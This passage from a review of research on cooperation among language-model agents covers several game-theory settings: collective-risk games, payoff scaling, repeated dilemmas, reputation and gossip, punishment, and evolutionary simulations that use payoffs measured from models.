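The usual prompt called the pool a "climate account" and included an instruction that the group must reach the target, but it gave individual agents no goal. The modeller chooses the payoffs in an evolutionary model, and an agent without a stated goal may not be trying to maximise them. An agent that contributes when the risk is zero may therefore be pursuing a different goal rather than misunderstanding the game.

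Huynh and colleagues tested this by first replacing the climate and duty language with neutral wording. This made little difference at zero risk, where the four models that had contributed before still averaged at least 18 units. The researchers then added an opening paragraph in which they told the agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, contributions from Claude and Gemini fell almost to nothing and Qwen's fell to about 5 units, while Grok's barely changed.

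The selfish goal had much less effect on how the models' contributions changed with the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk, where contributing nothing would have left everyone with far more on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk and the fair share at 90%. The researchers tested only one phrasing of the goal, and only in groups of identical models.

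### Correct answers that didn't change play

In 150 of the games, the researchers also questioned one agent in separate calls that could not affect the game. The models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. The researchers also asked whether an agent earns more on average by contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude was right 100% of the time, Gemini 99%, GPT-5.6 Luna 84% and Grok 46%. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing earns more, which is correct only at low risk.

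Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave different answers when the risk changed but contributed almost the same amount. At 10% risk, 97% of their answers in the first and fifth rounds favoured contributing nothing, yet the agents that gave those answers contributed 20.1 units on average. At 90% risk, they contributed 20.3 units.

This gap doesn't prove that the models identified their best move but didn't choose it. The question gave them two complete outcomes to compare, whereas choosing a move also requires predicting what the others will do. The prompt for a move also called for only the decision, which may have made the models less likely to work out the payoffs first.

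Games against scripted partners removed much of the uncertainty about what others would do. If five partners always contribute nothing, the group can't reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, it reaches the target without help. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing, but the models contributed something in all 500 of these games. An agent might reasonably contribute early on while it learns how its partners behave, but Qwen and Grok also contributed an average of 10 and 14 units per game, respectively, after the outcome was certain. The prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this waste.

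The language models did respond to their partners' behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 20 units when its partners contributed the fair share and 4.5 when they always gave the maximum. Qwen contributed most, about 30 units, when its partners gave nothing. For every model except Grok, partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk level explained at most 5%, including its interactions with partner type. Risk would explain half of the variation for an agent that always chose the best response.

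### Changing the numbers without changing the game

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change any player's best choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested whether it also leaves language models' behavior unchanged, using 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. The prompts described payoffs as penalties. Each player lost 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector lost nothing and its partner lost 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and had each model play against itself.

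| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The language models responded differently to payoff scale. Six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated responses, so averaging the models hides much of the effect. The largest departures came at the small scales. People also react to stakes, but usually modestly and when the stakes are large relative to their income.

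A standard learning model could in principle account for sensitivity to payoff scale. For a softmax Q-learner, larger payoffs have the same effect as a lower temperature, so they reduce cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Larger payoffs also favoured defection in the study's evolutionary baseline, where the share of agents that always defect rose from 27% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest. This share rose in all 80 combinations of settings tested. Among the language models, however, the share of games that looked most like constant defection fell from 44% to 28%, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

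Instructions also had unexpected effects. Each prompt told the agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. With larger penalties, this effect reversed for Claude and Gemini and disappeared for GPT, but persisted for Qwen and Grok. For Qwen, the difference was 91 percentage points with the small penalties and 68 with the larger ones.

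One possible cause, which the study doesn't test, is that some models read the penalties as rewards. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped. The option that the researchers count as cooperation would then earn an agent 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, so a selfish agent should choose it. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake easier to make, because they listed penalties but told agents to maximise a reward. The researchers checked that their records matched the intended payoffs, but not whether the models understood the dilemma. If misreading is common, some of the measured cooperation is an attempt to defect, and the contrast with the evolutionary baseline means less than it seems to.

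Within every model, the effect of scale also differed by a factor of about two depending on the language of the prompt, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. Differences in how each model responded to each language accounted for 17% of the variation in cooperation across conditions, compared with 5.8% for an effect of scale common to all models. The baseline can't represent these language differences because its only inputs are the payoffs and the copying rule. A modeller who measures cooperation in English with single-digit payoffs can't assume that the result will hold for agents that negotiate in Vietnamese over payoffs in the thousands.

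### When payoffs do shape choices

Language models respond much more clearly to payoffs in some one-shot games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played games with randomly chosen payoffs. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 and mutual defection 5. The other two payoffs varied, giving 121 games that included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, snowdrift games and harmony games, in which cooperating is always best.

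The researchers had three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, play each game 20 times. They then compared the models' cooperation rates in each game with those of the human players and with the Nash equilibrium. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match:

| | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
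| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | – |

Qwen played nearly as game theory recommends, while Llama predicted human choices better than the Nash equilibrium did. Both must have responded to the payoffs, since little else changed between games. But Llama cooperated most in games where a lone cooperator earns at least as much as the defector it meets. The original experimenters called people "envious" if they cooperated only when they couldn't earn less than their partner. Llama behaved this way even though the prompt explained that only its own points counted. An evolutionary model that assumed agents maximise their own payoff would therefore mispredict many of Llama's choices.

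Llama's results depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for a one-word choice, cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they asked for a long answer, guided the model through the reasoning in steps, and used Qwen to discard answers with mathematical or logical errors. They had also revised the instructions repeatedly until the models gave plausible answers. The close match is evidence that Llama can reproduce the human pattern under a carefully designed procedure, but it isn't evidence of how an agent built on Llama would behave with an ordinary prompt.

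Encouraging agents to reason more doesn't guarantee better results for the group. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* reports that highly rational language model agents can fail in dilemmas where contributions must reach a threshold. It also finds that outside incentives can be ineffective while resources are still scarce, so changing the payoffs may not change what agents do.

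### Possible explanations for the fair-share default

Risk aversion could explain why contributions in the collective-risk game stayed flat above zero risk. At 10% risk, an agent that contributes its share is choosing a certain 20 over a 90% chance of 40. On the scale economists usually use, where 0 means indifference to risk, this choice requires a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 0.85. An agent with a coefficient of 1 or more would contribute its share at any positive risk. That matches how Claude and Gemini played when they had a selfish goal, and risk aversion is compatible with their correct answers about average payoffs. But it can't explain contributions at zero risk or after the outcome is certain.

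Another possibility is that an equal split is a focal point, an option that stands out as the obvious choice. The usual prompt twice mentioned contributions of 2 per round, which is the equal split. When Huynh and colleagues deleted these mentions, Gemini still contributed exactly 2 in almost every case, presumably by dividing the target among the players and rounds. The focal point doesn't explain what Qwen and Grok did. Without the mentions, Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 units to 35 and Grok's rose to the maximum of 40, so the mentions had lowered their contributions.

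The default may also come from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and be helpful. A model trained to be considerate might contribute its share unless told otherwise. This would fit the large drop in contributions at zero risk when the prompt stated a selfish goal. Huynh and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Comparing an open-weight model before and after post-training would test it.

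Prompt wording can't account for the default as a whole, because average contributions from every model except Grok stayed within about one unit under two rewordings that kept the hints. Grok's average fell from 35 units to 21 under one of the rewordings. But wording also changed details that decide whether a group succeeds. The share of Qwen agents that contributed nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts. Without the hints, Qwen's groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, yet they earned about half as much because they contributed far more than necessary.

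### Selection among agents with fixed defaults

Evolutionary models don't require agents to understand payoffs, so selection could still act on language models with fixed defaults if users copy the ones that earn more. A language model that contributes 2 units whatever the risk resembles a hawk or a dove more than a Q-learner does, because its strategy is fixed.

Huynh and colleagues tested this idea with payoffs from 1,500 games in which two different models shared a group. They simulated a population whose members copy one another's choice of model by the Fermi rule. New models arrive only rarely, so most of the time every member uses the same model. The result is the long-run share of time that the whole population uses each model.

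When the population consisted of a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, the model that contributed least relative to the others in its group. Everyone in a group faces the same outcome, so whoever contributes less earns more. Qwen's long-run share was 89% at 10% risk, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. At 90% risk, the populations produced by selection would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were picked at random.

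In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, Gemini took over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk. The payoffs at 90% risk show why. One Qwen agent among five Gemini agents often makes the group miss the target by skipping its last contribution. In such a group, Qwen averages 9.5 and each Gemini agent 9.2, while agents in an all-Gemini group earn 20 each. Qwen would therefore be ahead if those six agents were the whole population. In a population of 30, however, a Gemini agent shares a group with the lone Qwen agent only 17% of the time, so it averages about 18.1, well above Qwen's 9.5.

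Adding one agent reverses the comparison. In a population of seven, each Gemini agent misses the Qwen agent's group one time in six and averages about 11.0, more than Qwen's 9.5. The full simulation also switches from favouring Qwen to favouring Gemini at seven agents when the risk is 90%, and at eight when it is 50%. A company that compared six agents working on one project and copied the highest earner could therefore spread a model that makes its projects fail. Comparing agents across many projects could favour a more reliable model.

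The result also depends on how strongly payoffs affect copying and on which models are available. With selection ten times weaker, no model's share exceeded 34% in the one-group population, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at 50% and 90% risk. GPT-5.6 Luna also won in the one-group population when Qwen was absent, and in the larger population at those risk levels when Gemini was absent.

Selection can't produce a behaviour that none of the models has. At 10% risk, agents would earn 36 each by contributing nothing, but none of the five models did this with the usual prompt. Selection favoured Qwen in both populations, and Qwen's groups earned only 19.5 per agent. Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated a selfish goal cut GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution at this risk by more than half, so prompt writers can introduce variation that selection among existing agents can't.

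Because the agents are this sensitive to prompts, payoffs measured under one prompt may not hold under another. Qwen won the one-group population because it contributed slightly less than its partners, but without the two hints it contributed far more than Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna did. It probably would not have won under that prompt, although the researchers ran the mixed groups only with the usual one. For other simulations that feed measured payoffs into an imitation model, such as the one by Willis and colleagues, researchers also need to measure the payoffs again under different prompts to see whether the same model wins.

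## Do repetition, reputation and punishment sustain cooperation among language model agents?

A language model that cooperates by default may stop when its prompt changes, and selection may favour a model that gives less. Evolutionary theory suggests that cooperation is more durable when agents may meet again, can learn how others have behaved, or can punish free-riders. In experiments with language models, repetition supports cooperation fairly well when partners stay the same. Reputation has mixed results, and most models seldom punish.

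### Repeated games with the same partner

In direct reciprocity, an agent helps a partner that may return the help later. This can sustain cooperation if another round is likely enough for the expected future gains to outweigh the gain from defecting now.

Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 2 per round, mutual defection earns 1, and a lone defector earns 3. Both players use grim trigger, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. If there is an 80% chance of another round each time, the game lasts five rounds on average, so a player that always cooperates expects 5 × 2 = 10. A player that defects from the start earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so it expects 3 + (4 × 1) = 7. If the chance of another round falls to 50%, both strategies earn 4 on average, and below 50% defection earns more.

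In most evolutionary models, agents have no prior knowledge of strategies and good ones emerge through selection, whereas language models have been trained on the literature on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, prompted each model 50 times for its move in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They labelled the moves L and R and used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

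The answers closely matched known strategies. GPT-4o played grim trigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama 3.3 played a generous form of tit-for-tat. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only after its partner has exploited it. GPT-5's strategy was between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift.

The models were worse at judging when a strategy suits the game. A partner that always defects against Forgiver alternately earns 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. The partner therefore gains nothing by defecting in an endless game, but if the game can end, it gains because the 5 comes first. With a 50% chance of another round, always defecting earns 7.3 on average and cooperating earns 6, yet Claude still played Forgiver. Llama also didn't adjust to the chance of another round, although its strategy happened to be an equilibrium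 at every probability tested. Only Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as that chance fell, roughly as theory predicts.

In games of exactly ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated in the last round, even though defecting there earns more whatever the partner does. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost every time, although selfish players can gain from cooperating in a repeated game.

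Older models differed just as much. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more forgiving than people, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as defecting permanently after its partner defects once.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium among selfish players:

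- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but players see each partner's recent record.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose their move by rules they know in advance. It might cooperate if everyone uses it and defect otherwise.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector in the example above had to pay its partner 2, cooperating would earn more whatever the partner did.

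For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the rules and voted on them.

The researchers used four games: the prisoner's dilemma from the example, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the recipient decides whether to share the returns.

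The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximise their own points, and they played in every possible combination. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which better-earning models spread by the replicator equation:

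| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation (also the records of the partner's past partners) | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
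| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

With no mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, provided another round is likely enough in the repeated versions. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory couldn't have predicted that contracts would recover 80% of the gain and reputation less than a third. Unlike repetition, contracts and mediators need an outside authority to enforce them.

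The researchers suspect that the models do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma partly because their training data contains so much about it. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since repetition worked even better in this unusual version of the trust game. Repetition worked worst in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, making it hard for reciprocity to begin.

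### Which models lost ground under selection

Each selection run started with equal shares of the six models and lasted 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and lowered every model's payoff. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection had the opposite effect, because models that cooperated reliably with one another earned more as the occasional defectors became rarer.

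A model's earnings in the mixed population were sometimes a poor guide to how it did later. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest. GPT-4o and the version of Gemini with reasoning also lost out in that run.

The averages for this game suggest why Qwen fell. It earned 1.78 per game in the mixed population, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all three cooperate, so some of that must have come at other players' expense. Claude, which the researchers describe as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, earned only 0.85. After selection changed the mix of partners, Qwen earned 1.47, slightly less than the most successful models. A company that chose Qwen for its results in a mixed test would have been relying on partners that might not stay in the population.

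### Why cooperation falls when partners change

When partners change, an agent can't expect the agent it helps to repay it. In indirect reciprocity, other agents help it because it has a reputation for helping. This works only if reputations are accurate enough.

Suppose a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 3, and each agent is donor and recipient equally often. Donors help everyone except the free-riders they recognise, and they recognise a free-rider with probability q. For each turn as donor and turn as recipient, an agent that helps earns 3 − 1 = 2. A free-rider gives up nothing but gets help only when it isn't recognised, so it earns 3(1 − q) on average. If q is 50%, the free-rider earns 1.5, less than an agent that helps. If q is 20%, it earns 2.4, which is more. In general, helping earns more when q times the recipient's gain exceeds the donor's loss, which is Hamilton's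 rule with the probability of recognition in place of relatedness.

Even accurate records of who helped whom may not be enough to sustain cooperation. If Ann refuses to help Bob because he is a free-rider, an observer who sees only the refusal may take Ann for a free-rider and refuse her in turn. Donors who help everybody avoid this problem, but they let free-riders prosper. The theoretical solution is a norm that excuses refusals to help free-riders. Applying it requires information about the recipient's past as well as the donor's.

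In CoopEval, this additional information didn't help. Average gains were 23% with it and 32% without it, although results varied so much between games that the difference is uncertain. The models appear to have used the records poorly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation helped an agent less than the theory assumes.

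The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. When reputation was available, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players would do, and none mentioned returning good or bad treatment. In the first round, most models also free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the traveller's dilemma at least half the time. When partners change, a few early defections can damage many later interactions.

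In the prisoner's dilemma, making another round more likely seemed to reduce cooperation, although it should support it. When players saw only their partner's record, gains fell from 54% with a 70% chance of another round to 41% with an 80% chance and 32% with a 90% chance. With the additional records, there was no steady trend (47%, 36% and 41%). The theory gives no reason for a decline, because all three chances of another round are above the 50% that grim trigger needs.

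Difficulty with long histories might explain some of this. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that giving language model agents more recall erodes their intention to cooperate, and *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) cites evidence that models have trouble inferring an opponent's strategy from past moves, even when they reason step by step. Models can do better in simpler settings. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma noticed a change in their opponent's strategy within a few rounds. They also matched or beat the best of 240 classic strategies in a tournament where each model only had to follow one opponent at a time.

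### The donor game over ten generations

The best-known study of reputation among language models, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), also let strategies evolve. It put 12 agents running on the same model through a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units and wrote its own strategy. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. Donors saw what fraction the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what fraction the agent who received that gift had given before then, and so on for up to three steps.

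After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions, and the process continued for ten generations. The researchers ran it five times for each model.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, donations rose over the generations in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, average wealth fell in all five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved for a while and then collapsed. In the study's examples, the opening donation falls from 20% in a first-generation GPT-4o strategy to 6% in a tenth-generation one, and rises from 40% to 62% for Claude.

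The condition for indirect reciprocity can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all three models. Recipients received twice what donors gave up, and after the first round donors always had some information about the recipient. Small differences at the start may have mattered more. In the three successful Claude runs, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is below some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish this.

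Claude's donors also seem to have made some use of the longer records, since cooperation increased less when the researchers showed them only the recipient's last gift. But the increase has two other possible explanations besides reputation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the way the model writes new strategies may account for part of the increase. And because each population ran on a single model, agents may have expected others to act as they did. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves if they infer that the stranger's decisions are correlated with their own.

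Newer models have replaced all three, and the results don't hold for their successors. In CoopEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 38% of the possible gain when it could see its partners' records, only slightly more than GPT-4o's 34%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation still differs by company and by model generation.

### Gossip among agents

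Agents in standard models of reputation can't talk, though they may keep a label for every other agent. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes one such model, in which everyone watches each interaction and labels the donor good or bad. Language models can explain what happened and judge it in words.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In its donation game, only the recipient sees what a donor does, but it can send everyone a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The donor in one round becomes a recipient in the next, so refusing to give saves the cost now but risks losing the benefit one round later. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is one third when helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient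 3.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time. With gossip, every model donated at least 60% of the time, and five donated at least 94% of the time. In most populations, all the agents ran on the same model, but an expectation that copies act alike can't explain the increase, because the copies mostly didn't donate without gossip.

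The models' use of gossip mostly followed the theory. Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among what Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. When the game had a known end, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, those models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, while some ordinary chat models still donated. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they checked the messages against their own experience.

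When the researchers replaced the messages with a signal of 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Some language models still did worse even when told. A theoretical model assumes that everyone already agrees on what a good reputation means, whereas these agents could use language to reach that agreement.

The test gave each agent only four chances to donate. CoopEval's results for reputation were much weaker, but the studies differ in their games, models and prompts as well as in gossip. The contrast therefore doesn't show that adding gossip would strengthen CoopEval's results. Zhu and colleagues also question whether cooperation was an equilibrium in the earlier donor game, because that game lasted a fixed 12 rounds. But Vallinder and Hughes hadn't told their agents the number of rounds, so those agents could not have planned for the last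 one.

### Punishment and free-riding

Punishment sustains cooperation if free-riders lose more from it than they gain by not contributing. But it creates a second dilemma, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and each agent would prefer others to do it.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a public goods experiment with human participants to sets of seven language model agents. In each of 15 rounds, every agent joined one of two groups and received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. In one of the groups, members could then spend a token to deduct 3 from another member or to give it 1.

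If all seven join this group, an agent that contributes nothing saves 20 tokens and loses 20 × 1.6/7 = 4.6 in returns, a net gain of 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. Rewards are less efficient, because the others would have to spend 18 tokens on rewarding a contributor to match the effect of those 6 tokens of punishment.

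| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
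| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, all from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, contributed less than the other models, and several often free-rode. Every language model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone, so punishment can't explain its cooperation.

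The donor game gives further evidence that models don't use punishment as people do. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors give up some of their own wealth to reduce a recipient's, Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of encounters and its populations became much poorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became richer, though it punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment alone may have caused the improvement, or it may have been chance, since Claude's runs varied a lot.

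The public goods results don't show that reasoning causes free-riding. The models differed in other ways, and within o3-mini average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, though the high setting had only one run. Cooperation also differed little when the same model was run with and without reasoning. In CoopEval's repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 63% of the possible gain with reasoning and 65% without it. When agents could gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 donated 100% of the time with reasoning and 94% without it.

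Zhu and colleagues propose instead that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives. This fits o1-mini, which chose the group without punishments or rewards 72% of the time. Theory predicts free-riding in that group, especially because the researchers changed the agents' labels every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Still, o1-mini's agents did worse collectively, earning an average of 39.8 tokens per round compared with 46.8 for Llama's. The two models were in separate populations, however, and if they shared a group, o1-mini could profit from Llama's contributions unless Llama's agents began to punish it.

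## What do imitation models predict when fed payoffs measured from language models?

In simulations that use payoffs measured from language models, cooperative strategies usually spread in repeated two-player games, while selfish ones take over in large anonymous groups. These results are compatible because a player can retaliate against its only partner but can't target one free-rider among 63 other players. Some of the published numbers depend more on the starting mix of strategies or the payoff scale than on how the models behaved.

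### Measured payoffs and assumed copying

These simulations start from an empirical game, like the ones Leibo and colleagues built for Gathering and Wolfpack. Researchers choose the competing types, such as several language models or one model with different instructions, have them play one another many times, and record the payoffs. They then put the payoffs into the replicator equation, the Moran process or the Fermi rule to see which types would spread. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did this with programs that Kimi-K2 wrote. Huynh and colleagues did it with five models in the collective-risk game and found that the favoured model changed with population size.

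In a conventional evolutionary model, the modeller invents the strategies and works out their payoffs from the rules of the game. Measured payoffs also reflect the mistakes and odd habits of real agents, which a modeller would probably leave out. But the modeller still assumes the copying, since no user or language model in these simulations decides to imitate anybody. Each type also keeps behaving as it did during the measurement, however common it becomes.

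α-Rank, the ranking method mentioned earlier, is a formal version of this procedure. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to trained agents such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo, using their win rates as payoffs. Each player's position in the game has its own population, in which everyone starts with the same agent. Occasionally one member switches to a different agent, and the others copy it with a probability that depends on payoffs until the newcomer has either taken over or disappeared. From the probabilities of these takeovers, α-Rank calculates how much time the populations would spend with each agent in the long run, and ranks the agents by that share.

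Unlike a simple league table, this ranking makes sense even when agents beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is also much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium in large games. The copying doesn't have to be realistic to rank agents usefully, but it does to forecast what real users will do.

### Aggressive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o turned into Python programs. They did this with each of three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request followed by self-criticism and rewriting, and a description of a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game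 theory terms.

The simulated population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Every agent played 1,000 rounds against every other, using a strategy drawn at random for each match from those with its attitude. The population then evolved by the Moran process, with each agent's total payoff as its fitness, until only one attitude was left.

When the population began with four agents of each attitude, aggression took over in only 4% to 19% of runs. GPT-4o's payoffs with the plain prompt show why. Two cooperative strategies each earned 3.00 per round when they played each other, but an aggressive strategy earned only 2.09 against a cooperative one because its partner soon retaliated. In the starting population, an aggressive agent would average 2.08 per round, compared with 2.47 for a cooperative or neutral one.

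Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. From an equal start, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Some of these leads were tiny, such as 39% of runs against 38% for the neutral attitude, which narrowly led in the other two combinations. The difference between the two attitudes matters little here, because with the plain prompt, neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 88% of rounds. The more reliable result is that aggression took over in only 2% to 27% of runs across the twelve combinations.

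Zúñiga Bolívar also found large differences between companies, with Gemini 2.5 Flash generally the most prone to aggressive takeovers. But a model from the same company turned each model's strategies into code, so differences in coding may explain some of the differences between companies. The 500 runs reduce only the randomness of the simulated copying, because they all draw on the same 25 strategies per attitude. A fresh set from the same model might give different results.

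### How much of the result is chance?

A third is the right benchmark for an equal start because, when payoffs make no difference in the Moran process, each of the 12 agents is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population. An attitude then takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. Willis and colleagues therefore interpret an attitude as having an advantage if it wins more often than its starting share, and a disadvantage if it wins less often.

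Both studies also started some populations with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones, which makes the benchmark for aggression 67%. Without noise, aggression took over in 12% to 65% of runs for Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, so selection worked against it in most cases, often strongly. With noise, which gave every move a 10% chance of being flipped, the range was 52% to 77%.

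Ten of the twelve noisy results are within seven percentage points of the benchmark. Over 500 runs, chance alone would usually give a figure between about 63% and 71%, and five of the twelve results fall in that range. The two largest departures are in opposite directions, at 52% for GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt and 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the real-world prompt. Most of the aggressive victories in this condition are therefore expected when two thirds of the population starts out aggressive, and are not evidence that language models drift towards aggression.

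Some results are close to the benchmark partly because selection is weak and the population is small. For GPT-4o with noise and the real-world prompt, a cooperative agent in the aggressive-majority population earns a measured payoff of 2.25 per round and an aggressive agent earns 2.13, a difference of about 6%. If the cooperative and neutral agents kept a constant 6% advantage, either cooperation or neutrality would take over in about 41% of runs instead of 33%. Aggression would take over in the other 59%, close to the 60% in the simulation. In a population of 512 with the same starting shares, the same advantage would make an aggressive takeover almost impossible.

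Selection can also be strong but favor different strategies depending on the population's makeup. With GPT-4o's plain prompt and no noise, aggressive strategies earn more than the others against aggressive opponents and less against everyone else. In a population with eight aggressive agents, these effects cancel out, and every attitude earns about 1.94 per round. Aggression took over in 66% of the runs that started from this population, almost exactly its starting share. Payoffs still affected these runs, because whichever side gained members by chance then earned more than the other.

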